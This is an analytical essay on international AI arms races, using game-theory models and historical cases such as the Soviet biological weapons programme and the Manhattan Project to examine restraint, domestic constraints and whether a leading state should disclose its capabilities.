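| Leader | Races | sW/(1 − s) × (exp(B) − 1) × (1 − P) − 1 | 1.35 |
| Laggard | Pauses | W/(1 − s) × (1 − exp(−B)) × P − 1 | 3.56 |
| Laggard | Races | sW/(1 − s) × (exp(B) − 1) × P − 1 | 16.4 |

The leader's and laggard's formulas differ only in the chance of losing an even-handed race, which is 1 − P for the leader and P for the laggard. A state that expects to lose therefore has to fear disaster more before it will hold back.

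The value of C determines which of four "worlds" the states are in. In Preemption, both race. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Trust, as in the coffee-shop game, they may both pause or both race, depending on what each expects the other to do.

In the example, the states are in Preemption if C is below 1.35, in Subversion between 1.35 and 3.56, and in Safe Harmony above that. Trust does not occur with this gap. If the states were level, Trust would occur for C between 1.59 and 8.86, and Subversion would disappear.

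### Does restraint tempt the laggard or reassure it?

The same example shows what the leader's choice does to the laggard's incentives. The gains are fractions of the value of a safe win.

| | Leader pauses | Leader races |
|---|---|---|
| Laggard's chance of winning if it pauses | 12% | 3% |
| Laggard's chance of winning if it races | 38% | 12% |
| Laggard's gain from racing, C = 1 | 0.145 | 0.068 |
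| Laggard's gain from racing, C = 5 | −0.081 | 0.050 |
| Chance of catastrophe if the laggard pauses | 0% | 14.6% |
| Chance of catastrophe if the laggard races | 5.7% | 15% |

A laggard with C = 1 gains about twice as much from racing if the leader pauses. Racing then adds 26 percentage points to its chance of winning, compared with 9 if the leader races too.

By contrast, a laggard with C = 5 does what the leader does. If the leader pauses, any catastrophe would be the laggard's own doing, and the chance of winning isn't worth the extra 5.7 percent risk. If the leader races, the world already faces a risk of almost 15 percent, and the laggard adds less than half a percentage point by joining in, so it races too.

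So the leader's restraint makes racing more attractive to a laggard that has little fear of disaster, but less attractive to one that fears it a lot. In this example, the effect reverses when C is about 2.5, and the laggard stops racing when C is above 3.56.

A bigger temptation does not necessarily change what the laggard does. With C = 1, it races whether the leader pauses or not. At the levels of uncertainty that Roussel and colleagues consider, any laggard that would pause if the leader raced would also pause if the leader paused. But racing may have costs that the model leaves out, such as sanctions or the expense of the programme. If these lowered the laggard's payoff from racing by a further 0.1, a laggard with C = 1 would race only if the leader paused.

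Restraint can also make the world safer without changing what the laggard does. With C = 1, an unrestricted leader would race, because C is below its threshold of 1.35. If a law forces the leader to pause, the laggard still races, but the chance of catastrophe falls from 15 percent to 5.7 percent, because the leader will probably still win and will do so safely.

The leader's government might still want to repeal the law, because it lowers the leader's chance of winning from 88 to 62 percent. The leader's expected payoff also falls, from 0.60 to 0.57, even after counting the lower risk of catastrophe. Most of the benefit of the leader's restraint goes to the laggard, whose payoff rises from −0.05 to 0.26.

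A more reckless laggard would reduce the safety benefit. Stafford and colleagues expect a laggard's shortcut to be more dangerous than the leader's, whereas this model gives both a 15 percent risk. But if the odds of winning stayed the same, the leader's pause would make the world less safe only if the laggard's risk were above 51 percent.

A joint pause is easier when there is more uncertainty about the technology or when the winner's advantage is smaller. With σ = 0.1, the laggard joins a pause once C is above 3.56. With σ = 0.2, it joins once C is above 1.57, because cutting corners improves its odds less.

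These results depend on the model's odd assumption that a state that "pauses" can still win the race. The word therefore describes slow, careful development better than a complete stop. A law requiring extra tests would count as a pause in this sense, but a law closing the leader's laboratories would not, because the laggard could then win by carrying on.

The model also does not include laws. Each state is a single rational actor that pauses only when it wants to, and the example above represents a domestic constraint as a pause that the leader cannot refuse. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that real governments play "nested games" at home. An American administration facing an election within four years may favour short-term decisions at the expense of the country's long-term interest. A laggard that expects the next administration to lift a restriction might hurry to use the time before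 then.

Finally, the laggard in the model knows what the leader is doing, but in reality it may have to guess. With C = 5, the laggard does better to pause only if it thinks there is at least a 38 percent chance that the leader is really pausing, so a restriction on the leader has no effect on the laggard's choice if the laggard doesn't believe in it.

### The Soviet Union after 1969

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons programme. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* describes growing pressure on Nixon at the time, at home and abroad, over the use of tear gas and defoliants in Vietnam. The United States destroyed its stockpiles and converted its facilities. In April 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and possession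 of such weapons.

By then the Soviet leadership had decided to do the reverse. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), written testimony by a historian of the programme, reports that the Central Committee approved a massive expansion at the end of 1971. The programme came to include 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities. Some were reserve factories that together could have started making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents and their delivery systems.

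At first sight this looks like Subversion, in which a laggard sees the leader stop and tries to overtake it. The Soviet Union was behind in the science. Under Stalin and Khrushchev, the agronomist Trofim Lysenko had suppressed genetics, and in the early 1970s most Soviet microbiologists did not understand molecular biology. Zilinskas (2016) argues in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that the military hoped for a technological surprise. Rivals could not prepare defences against new weapons they did not know about.

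American restraint probably made such a surprise easier. Davis (1999) writes in *Nuclear blindness* that after the renunciation and the treaty, Western governments closed intelligence desks, cut budgets and moved or retired the people who understood the subject.

#### What Moscow believed

But Soviet decision-makers may not have believed that the United States had stopped developing biological weapons. Former weapons scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that they all had to attend briefings where the KGB, the security service, said the Americans were still developing these weapons, so the Soviet Union had to do the same.

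In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a visit to former American weapons buildings that were becoming cancer research laboratories, and complained that the visit was superficial. According to Zilinskas, Soviet officials could tell themselves that the United States had closed its military laboratories and moved the work to universities and private companies. The Soviet Union was itself hiding much of its programme in Biopreparat, which was civilian only in name.

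Zilinskas thinks the heads of the intelligence services must have known the truth but did not necessarily pass it on. Military intelligence habitually exaggerated American capabilities, which helped generals get money for the weapons they wanted. American openness could also mislead. In 1970 an American army journal published an article on "ethnic weapons", pathogens that would harm only some populations. A similar article in the Soviet Union would almost always have meant official approval of the idea.

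The United States also undermined its own signal. From 1965, the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After November 1969, without other agencies' knowledge, they used a double agent to tell Moscow that the offensive programme was continuing in secret. The White House and the CIA found out in early 1971, and the messages stopped by mid-1971.

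Historians disagree about how much the deception mattered, and Leitenberg's own work supports both views. He interviewed former Soviet officials and concluded that the deception did not affect the decision to violate the treaty. But according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), he and Zilinskas argue in their history that Soviet officials appear to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly believed the Americans were doing so. Both could be true if the false belief affected how much anthrax the Soviets produced but not their decision to violate the treaty.

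What Soviet leaders believed matters for what a restrained leader should do. Better proof that the United States had stopped might have helped if they thought it was cheating, but would have made no difference if they knew it had stopped and wanted to exploit that. The records of the decision are still secret.

#### Would the programme have grown anyway?

Several of the Soviet Union's motives for its biological weapons programme had little to do with American restraint. The programme began in 1928, when no other country had one. The military wanted almost any new Western technology, and both China and the United States were likely targets for the weapons.

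Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money for Soviet biology. He reportedly said that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, may also have wanted a large military programme to satisfy opponents of better relations with the West.

One former Biopreparat scientist claimed that in the late 1960s, before Ovchinnikov's campaign, the military command considered closing the programme. Some officials thought that nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary, and Zilinskas suggests that the American decision might have strengthened their case. The officials who wanted to close the programme lost because their opponents had a new technology to offer and could claim that the Americans were secretly working on it.

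The case shows that a leader's restraint does not guarantee its rival's. It is weaker evidence that restraint caused the expansion, since the Soviet Union had reasons to expand its programme either way. The United States also gave up little it considered valuable. It still had its nuclear weapons, and one of its stated reasons for ending its own programme was that biological weapons were not militarily useful. A government would find it much harder to give up AI that it expected to decide a war.

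#### The accident at Sverdlovsk

The Soviet programme also shows the kind of risk a laggard can take. In April 1979, people in Sverdlovsk began to die of anthrax, which Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) traced most of the victims to a strip about four kilometres long, downwind of a military microbiology facility. Livestock died in villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. The wind had blown in that direction on 2 April, shortly before the first people fell ill.

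The researchers gathered details of 66 people who died and 11 who survived. An official list names 68 dead. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the accident as an example of the dangers of technology races, but they wrongly date it to 1982 and put the deaths at over 100.

Anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, so the accident stayed local. Smallpox released in an open-air weapons test in the early 1970s could have spread much further. It infected a scientist on a passing research ship, who started a fatal outbreak in the port of Aralsk. Both accidents involved diseases the Soviet Union had weaponised before the expansion, so they show the programme's overall danger rather than the extra danger from racing after 1969.

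The programme continued after the Sverdlovsk accident. The authorities closed the production plant and moved its work to Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. The KGB confiscated the hospital records.

### Do democracies become less careful against autocracies?

A government that can hide an accident may have less to lose from one. Emery-Xu and colleagues explore this idea in an extension of their model. In the main version, a disaster is equally bad for every state. In the extension, they assume it is worse for democracies, because democracies tend to take more care than autocracies to avoid casualties in war.

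According to Proposition 8 of the paper, when the states in a race would lose more from a disaster on average, the expected level of safety rises or stays the same, whatever the states know about each other's capabilities. Races that are more likely to involve autocracies are therefore more dangerous. Part of the extra danger comes from democracies, which choose a lower level of safety against an autocracy than against another democracy because they respond to the autocracy's corner-cutting.

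The example from Roussel and colleagues is similar. With C = 1, the leader would pause if the laggard did, but the laggard races, so the leader races too. A leader that prefers caution may therefore still race against a less careful rival. A law that its government cannot easily change might hold it back, though the leader would then be less likely to win.

In this extension, "regime type" is only a number for how much a disaster would hurt each state. The model doesn't include elections, courts or newspapers, so a dictator who expected to lose power after an accident would count as a democracy. Before applying the result to a particular state, an analyst would have to ask who would suffer from a disaster there and whether they could punish the government for it.

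### Public opposition to autonomous weapons

Public opinion could limit a democracy's use of military AI, but the limit may weaken if a rival goes ahead. Horowitz (2016) tested this in *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* with survey experiments on Americans. Respondents were more supportive of developing autonomous weapons if they read that other countries or non-state groups were doing so. They were also much more willing to use such weapons if this would protect American troops.

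Horowitz's work predates the drone war in Ukraine, so current opinion may be different. A more recent experiment, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka's *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024), found that Americans' attitudes to autonomous weapons depended significantly on whether they thought these weapons were more prone to error than weapons under human control. The experiment did not test the effect of a rival's programme, but its result suggests that opposition would weaken as the technology improved, which could add to the risk compensation that Stafford and colleagues describe.

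If opposition among the leader's public depends on what rivals do, a laggard cannot count on it. Racing openly might persuade that public to drop the restriction that was helping the laggard, so the laggard would have a reason to race in secret, as the Soviet Union did. But survey answers are weak evidence of what a government will do, and a law can remain in force after the public has changed its mind.

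#### Cheaper wars, weaker limits

Autonomous weapons may weaken another domestic limit on leaders, the public's reluctance to see its soldiers die. Leaders who can fight without heavy casualties have less to fear from voters. Sterbenz and Trager (2019) note in *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats* that no American pilot died in 568 drone strikes between 2002 and 2015.

The authors express a state's willingness to fight as a simple inequality. It is willing if

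p × v > c

where p is its chance of winning, v is the value of what it is fighting over and c is the cost of the war. Suppose a state has a 90 percent chance of winning something worth 10. It will not fight if the war would cost 12, but it will if autonomous weapons reduce the cost to 4. It may then start to threaten other states over issues that it used to ignore.

Sterbenz and Trager expect this mainly when a strong state faces a weak one. If the opponent can bomb its cities, the strong state will still suffer badly in a war, no matter how few soldiers it sends. A nuclear-armed laggard therefore has less reason to worry about the leader's drones than a laggard that cannot strike back.

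Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, are more worried about wars between equals. They agree that autonomous weapons reduce the domestic backlash against attacking a weaker country, but think the weapons could also make it easier for major powers to start small conflicts with each other, which might then escalate. They recommend that states keep a significant number of humans on the battlefield, partly so that wars remain politically damaging.

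Neither paper tests its prediction against data on wars. If the prediction is right, a laggard may have two reasons to race when the leader automates its forces. The laggard falls further behind, and it can no longer rely on the leader's voters to oppose a war against it. That would make losing the race more dangerous even if the leader's intentions had not changed.

### Does law bind only one side?

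In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that an agreement on AI would hold back only the United States. American courts and agencies would "more or less" enforce it, they say, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that nobody in China obeyed it. They think China favours AI arms control for this reason, and because it is behind and would benefit if everyone else slowed down. They want the United States to go as fast as possible and to deny China chips and other inputs.

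They rely on two precedents. Germany violated the Treaty of Versailles between the world wars, and the Soviet Union had a very poor record of keeping arms control treaties, while American institutions prevented the United States from cheating. They add that a state willing to cheat could learn more about the weapons covered by a treaty than one that complied.

The Biological Weapons Convention supports part of their argument. The Soviet Union violated it from the day it took effect, and the United States did not. But the treaty was unusually easy to violate. The Americans and Soviets had removed the on-site inspections proposed in a British draft. The Soviet Union also began expanding its weapons program before the treaty existed, so the treaty did not create the imbalance. Dodge and Hochberg themselves say that other governments knew about German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and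 lacked the will to respond.

An agreement that only the leader keeps is Subversion. In the example with C = 1, the leader's chance of winning falls from 88 to 62 percent, so Dodge and Hochberg are right that the leader would give something up. But the chance of catastrophe also falls by more than half, and they do not count that as a benefit. Whether a one-sided pause is worthwhile for the leader depends on how bad a catastrophe would be, and in this example it is worthwhile once C is above 1.35.

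#### Limits in authoritarian states

One reply to Dodge and Hochberg is that authoritarian governments face domestic constraints too. In the Soviet Union, rival military factions disagreed about whether biological weapons were worth having, and scientists competed for money. These pressures nearly ended the programme in the late 1960s and then helped to expand it.

Officials could also stop a leader from keeping a promise. Even a ruler who faces no court or parliament may be unable to make a ministry obey. Leitenberg writes that military officials habitually lied to Mikhail Gorbachev and the Politburo. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin promised the American president and the British prime minister that he would abolish the programme, but he left the officials who had run it in their posts. Zilinskas reports that the defence ministry undermined Yeltsin's attempt to close it.

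Outsiders can seldom see such limits while they matter, so the limits may restrain a state without reassuring its rivals. Western governments learned most of what they know about the Soviet programme from defectors and from scientists who spoke after the country collapsed.

#### Limits that a rival can see

Another reply is that visible limits can make a democracy's promises easier to believe. Sterbenz and Trager describe a well-known argument that voters may punish an elected leader who threatens another state in public and then backs down. That risk gives the other state more reason to take the threat seriously.

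The same reasoning could apply to promises of restraint. A government that secretly broke its own law would risk lawsuits, leaks and defeat at the next election. A laggard that understood this might believe a promise of restraint written into law, even if it would not believe one made in a speech.

But the argument is weaker for promises than for threats. Horowitz's results suggest that voters who would punish a leader for backing down might reward one who dropped a restriction to keep up with a rival. The Soviet reaction to the American renunciation points to another problem. American and foreign journalists watched the weapons being destroyed, but Soviet officials could still imagine secret work in universities and companies. A limit can reassure a laggard only if the laggard can see that it covers the places where it suspects the leader might cheat.

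## Whether to show a rival where the race stands

A leader that opens its laboratories to prove it is keeping a promise also shows how far ahead it is, which may calm or alarm the laggard.

### A model of what each state knows

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare these effects in a model of two states developing a dangerous military technology. Each state starts with a capability x between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance in the race is x − s. The winner uses the technology, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that harms both states equally.

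A safe win is worth 1, a disaster 0 and a rival's safe win 1 − η, where η is enmity. This is the scale of the simple rule above with 1 added to every outcome. A state's expected payoff is

chance of winning × s + chance of losing × (1 − η) × s′

where s′ is the rival's safety. The chance of winning depends on the performance of the two states, k and k′, and on decisiveness, m:

chance of winning = exp(m × k) / (exp(m × k) + exp(m × k′))

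If m is 0, each state has a 50 percent chance of winning the race. A state with a performance lead of 0.3 has a 57 percent chance of winning at m = 1, 82 percent at m = 5 and 95 percent at m = 10.

The authors expect decisiveness to rise as people come to understand a technology. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much an extra year's effort would achieve. By 1942 the Americans could forecast when their bombs would be ready.

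The model has three versions, which differ only in what the states know about capabilities.

- **Unknown:** neither state knows its own capability or its rival's. Each thinks it has even odds, so neither is desperate.
- **Private:** each state knows only its own capability. A weak state assumes that it is probably behind and cuts safety, while a strong one can afford to be careful.
- **Public:** both states know both capabilities, and their choices depend on the gap.

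The table shows what the model's equations give in the public case when enmity is 0.9. The safety levels are for m = 10.

| Capability gap | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Chance of disaster, m = 10 | Chance of disaster, m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 78% | 56% |
| 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 68% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 18% | 15% |
| 1.2 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1% | 5% |

At m = 1, both states choose full safety whatever the gap, because cutting corners hardly improves their chances.

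In a decisive race, disclosure makes things safer if the states turn out to be far apart and more dangerous if they are close. Averaging over all the capabilities the two states might have, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is safer than private information unless decisiveness is high. In their example, with η = 0.9 and μ = 1.44, private information becomes safer at m = 6, where a performance lead of 0.3 gives an 86 percent chance of winning. It is always at least as safe for neither state to know even its own capability as for each to know only its own, but a government can hardly avoid knowing its own strength.

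Someone writing general rules on openness should use the average, but a government that already has a good estimate of the gap should use the row of the table that fits its situation. Narrow gaps are fairly common in this example. Two states with random capabilities are within 0.3 of each other 37 percent of the time, and more than 0.9 apart only 14 percent of the time.

#### Who relaxes when the gap is wide?

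In the table, the leader's safety rises from 0.22 to 1 as the gap grows from 0 to 1.2, while the laggard's stays at about 0.2. The race becomes safer because the careful leader nearly always wins, and in the model only the winner's technology can cause a disaster.

That assumption is doubtful for technologies that both sides test or deploy along the way. In an extension, the winner's safety counts for a share γ of the total and the loser's for the rest. Whatever the states know, the danger rises as the loser's share grows, partly because each state gets less of the benefit of its own caution. In the unknown case, with η = 0.9, μ = 1.44 and the better performer always winning, the chance of disaster is 20 percent if only the winner's safety matters and 56 percent if both states' safety matters equally.

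This helps to explain an apparent conflict with Stafford and colleagues, who found that a capable and bitter laggard can be most dangerous when it is behind. Their laggard can use its technology before the leader wins. If a real laggard can do the same, showing it that it is far behind might make the leader careful but leave the laggard as reckless as before, or more so.

### Is it better not to know?

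Emery-Xu and colleagues built on an earlier model with a gloomier result. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes teams competing to build the first powerful AI. The payoffs are the same, and each team's score is again its capability minus its safety. The paper concludes that the more teams know about each other's capabilities, and about their own, the greater the danger.

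The crucial difference is that luck plays no part, so the team with the highest score always wins, as if m were infinite. Suppose both teams know the gap, Δ. If the second team loses, its payoff is 1 − e times the leader's safety level, where e is enmity. To win, it will cut its own safety to that level but no further. The leader therefore has to cut its safety to Δ/e to stay ahead. With e = 0.9 and a gap of 0.09, the leader's safety level is 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90 percent.

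Luck weakens this pressure. A leader in a public race uses much of its advantage on safety, which leaves the two sides close in performance, where a small change in performance matters most. If the sides are exactly level, cutting safety by 0.1 raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 73 percent when decisiveness (m) is 10, but only to 52 percent when m is 1. States in a public race therefore quickly become more careful as decisiveness falls. In a private race the winner is usually well ahead in performance, so a little more luck has less effect on the incentive to cut safety, and weak states keep cutting it.

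Even without luck, the warning about information is too broad. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams.

| Enmity | Maximum capability, μ | Unknown | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the last row, public information is safer than private information. The paper notes this exception, which arises when enmity is low and cutting corners matters a lot compared with skill.

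Neither model lets a state watch its rival and respond. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) makes this criticism of Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which teams choose only once. In a longer race, information can also help a state catch a rival that breaks an arrangement to go slowly. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms' internal capabilities become visible only after a delay. A longer delay makes cheating more attractive because a cheat can build a bigger lead before anyone can respond. Prompt disclosure could therefore support a pause even in a close race where a single announcement would have caused alarm.

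### Missiles, satellites and a secret bomb

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with several Cold War cases. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". He hoped that the Americans would think themselves hopelessly behind and give way. The US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, but the United States responded by building faster. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had 4 such missiles, compared with its own 40.

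The paper suggests that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented a dangerous race. Disclosure might have removed the initial panic, but it would also have exposed Soviet weakness. The United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so most of its build-up came after it discovered it was ahead.

Sputnik, the first satellite, is their example of a close race made public. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme a low priority, but he sped it up after the Soviet launch in October 1957. An American attempt failed in December, and the first American satellite reached orbit four months after Sputnik.

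South Africa did the opposite and hid its progress. It had its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and built five more by 1990, without setting off a race with its rivals. Secrecy also helped it avoid retaliation by the superpowers, so the case doesn't show that ignorance alone kept its rivals from racing.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been cited as an example of what happens when everyone can see a wide gap. Countries such as Argentina and Brazil could have built weapons but did not join a race they would have lost. The treaty also offers them peaceful nuclear technology, and they would face consequences if they cheated, so the visible gap is only one of several reasons for their restraint.

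### The German bomb

The Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs, is a harder test of the model, in which a leader becomes more careful when it learns it is far ahead. The Allies learned that they were far ahead of Germany.

Fear of a German bomb peaked in mid-1942. *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015) quotes a June 1942 memo in which the physicist Arthur Compton warned that Germany could be "dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Compton had no intelligence about the German programme. He assumed that German scientists knew what the Americans knew, and the warning supported his case for speeding up his own work.

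German scientists knew much of it but drew the opposite conclusion. Around the time the Americans moved from research to production, the Germans judged a bomb too expensive to build during the war and thought it extremely unlikely that anyone else would succeed. By the end of 1942, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, they had decided that a bomb project would probably fail, though research continued.

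The Allies found this out slowly:

- By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was going nowhere. It had a spy in Germany, could easily follow the movements of the physicist Werner Heisenberg and saw no sign of the industry a bomb would need.
- In January 1944, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, agreed that a German bomb was unlikely but refused to rely on it. The Germans had uranium and had shown an early interest, and failing to see a project did not prove that there wasn't one.
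- In February 1944, Secretary of War Henry Stimson told members of Congress that "we are probably in a race with the enemy". By June he was speaking of the race in the past tense.
- In November 1944, Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of a mission that searched captured laboratories, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon. Groves does not seem to have been fully convinced until the spring of 1945.

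None of this slowed the project. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave its Los Alamos laboratory once it was clear that Germany was not a serious competitor. The others carried out the first nuclear test in July 1945, even though some had worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations had shown that this was improbable, but Emery-Xu and colleagues report that the physicist Edward Teller and others remained uneasy until the test was over.

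Emery-Xu and colleagues think the American government put speed before safety partly because it was uncertain about Germany. They quote Albert Einstein's later remark that, had he known Germany would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb." Einstein's regret is good evidence about how the project started, but it gives little reason to think better information in 1944 would have stopped it. By then the bomb had another purpose. Wellerstein describes a gradual shift from deterring Germany to attacking Japan, which had no bomb of its own. Groves could also use the remaining doubt about Germany to justify almost anything, because a German bomb would have been so terrible.

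His caution was reasonable. American experts later thought that the Soviet Union would probably not have a bomb before 1953, but it tested one in 1949.

American secrecy may also have helped keep Germany out of the race. A public demonstration in 1943 would have shown German scientists that a bomb was possible, which they doubted. A state that shows off a new weapon always reveals that such a weapon can be built, and to a rival that had given up, this may matter more than learning where the race stands.

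### How to show a lead

A boast like Khrushchev's is cheap talk. Stronger evidence of a lead usually gives something away.

Anyone can test a product on the market, so a public release is strong evidence that the developer has at least that much capability. It reveals little about what the developer has kept back. It also gives rivals something to copy, including through distillation.

**Outside evaluations.** An independent tester can publish scores without publishing the methods behind them. But a rival government has to trust the tester, and a developer that wants to look weak could submit an inferior system. Testers also need time. In his paper for the RAND and University of Pennsylvania collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage writes that leading companies now typically report days or weeks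 of external testing. Two years earlier, some had held models back for many months.

The American and Soviet hydrogen bomb tests of 1952 and 1953 left little doubt about each side's progress. But a rival convinced by a demonstration also learns which goal is worth pursuing. OpenAI has reported that it began working on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) cites this as evidence that AI companies respond to news of each other's progress.

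**Inspection of computing sites.** Computing power is easier to observe than software because advanced AI needs large numbers of specialised chips, which come from few suppliers and use a lot of electricity. Brundage notes that it is still an imperfect guide to capability, since a country may operate a data centre on foreign soil, the same chips can do many kinds of work, and better algorithms get more out of each chip. One remedy would be for states to account for how they used all but a small share of their computing power.

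Inspectors who also looked at the software would learn more, but so would the rival. In the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe warn that intrusive inspections could reveal military weaknesses by exposing algorithms, training data and patterns of deployment. Leaked information can be valuable to a rival. For example, spying probably brought the Soviet atomic bomb forward by a year or two, according to a historical estimate that Emery-Xu and colleagues cite.

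Openness can also help a saboteur. Karl Mueller, another contributor, lists concealment as one defence against attacks on AI laboratories, chip factories, data centres and their power supplies. He accepts that transparency may make a rival less suspicious, but says it will also tend to make it better able to attack. A leader could reduce this risk by reporting its total computing capacity without saying which sites matter most.

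Every method also has to overcome the suspicion that the sender is exaggerating or hiding something. Mueller notes that AI companies have strong reasons to exaggerate what the technology will do, because that attracts investment. When a government wants to calm a rival, its own companies may be announcing that success is near. Racing also makes honest disclosure rarer because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, it tends to promote secrecy.

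### A warning is also a signal

Sometimes a leader has to reveal a capability to protect people from it. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The company restricted access to the model and helped defenders repair the flaws. Competitors also learned from the announcement that such a model existed. OpenAI's chief executive described the presentation as "fear-based marketing". OpenAI soon expanded its own programme for giving trusted users access to cybersecurity tools, but public records don't show whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's release plans.

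Ding models this problem with two laboratories. The first is more likely to find verifiable evidence of a danger if its research is advanced. If it publishes a warning, defenders act, but the second laboratory may guess that the first is ahead and speed up.

In Ding's example, 70 percent of such findings come from advanced laboratories, and the rival gains by speeding up if it thinks the sender is at least 60 percent likely to be advanced. If the rival always sped up after a warning, many advanced laboratories would keep quiet, because they have the most to lose. Warnings would then come mainly from less advanced laboratories, and the rival would no longer gain by speeding up. The two sides settle where the rival speeds up after 61 percent of public warnings.

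Ding then adds a confidential channel that the rival cannot see, though it reaches somewhat fewer defenders. Some advanced laboratories switch to it. The rival now speeds up after only 8 percent of public warnings, and more findings reach defenders. Overall, reporting lowers the chance of an accident by 0.16 percentage points instead of 0.02.

Paying laboratories to warn the public can backfire. In the example without a confidential channel, if the total benefit of reporting rises from 4 to 7 units, the rival speeds up after every warning and reporting makes an accident more likely.

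These numbers are illustrative, and states might react differently from companies. The comparison also assumes that the rival can still catch up. Ding notes that if the lead were too large to close, news of progress would discourage the rival.

### Ambiguity or speed?

Two papers in the collection, published in September 2025, disagree about whether governments should worry more about not knowing where the race stands or about how fast it is going.

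Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period before AGI in which states cannot judge each other's capabilities, intentions or limits. They assume the worst, and may strike early for fear of facing a stronger enemy later. Her precedent is 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Kreps would accept fast development if governments could follow it through published evaluations, the scale of training and similar indicators. AGI itself might then help leaders foresee how a crisis could escalate.

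Brundage thinks speed is the danger. Companies and governments cut corners when they compete, and the consequences get worse as AI becomes more capable. A military crisis between automated systems could escalate before any human understood it. Cold War rivals had years to develop hotlines and habits of restraint, but AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months.

Part of the disagreement comes from different forecasts. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, which would mean a very long period of ambiguity. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Progress since then has been much closer to Brundage's timetable. Faster progress shortens the period Kreps fears but also leaves less time to build the transparency she relies on.

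Kreps and Emery-Xu et al. also have different disasters in mind. Kreps is mainly concerned with wars that begin with a misjudgement, and better information could well prevent some of those. In Emery-Xu et al.'s model, the disaster comes from unsafe technology, and knowing that the race is close can make that disaster more likely. Disclosing where the race stands might therefore reduce the risk of war while increasing the risk from unsafe technology.

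Kreps's case is weakest on how states would stay transparent during a fast race. She concedes that a state that opens up while its rival stays secret may be at a disadvantage, and that China might benefit from secrecy in its own view. She proposes moving in small, verifiable steps. Brundage also wants audits and tracking of computing power, so the two agree on more than their titles suggest. But if a race is already fast and close, knowing who is ahead will not by itself slow it. Governments would do better to start with shared safety standards and ways to verify compliance.

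### When to disclose, to whom and in what detail

A government deciding whether to reveal its position should first ask what its rival believes now. It gains little by proving a lead that the rival takes for granted. The most useful disclosure corrects a mistake that is making the rival reckless, such as the rival's belief that it is nearly level when it is far behind, or that it faces a secret programme that doesn't exist.

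The leader then needs to estimate how the rival would react to the truth. If small leads decide the race and the gap is narrow, the leader does better not to announce the ranking. If the gap is wide, the decision depends largely on whether the laggard has a technology it could use before losing, and on how much it fears defeat. A bitter laggard with a usable weapon needs some assurance about what defeat would mean before the leader shows it proof that it will lose.

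Evidence of where the race stands may also reveal other things to a rival. A test score may give away little, but a working demonstration may show a discouraged rival that the goal is within reach, and a site visit may show it which sites to bomb.

| Situation | When to disclose | To whom | In what detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide lead over a rival that can tolerate defeat | Before the rival commits itself to a crash programme | The rival government, through testers both sides trust | Results on agreed tests and total computing capacity, without methods |
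| Wide lead over a bitter rival with usable technology | Only together with assurances about what defeat would mean | The rival government, privately | Enough to establish the gap, without the locations of critical sites |
| Narrow lead in a decisive race | Not voluntarily, unless both sides are monitoring a pause | The state's own overseers | Full results, kept secret |
| Discovery of a dangerous capability | As soon as the evidence is solid | First those who can repair the weakness, then the public | The weakness and its remedy, but not how the system found it |
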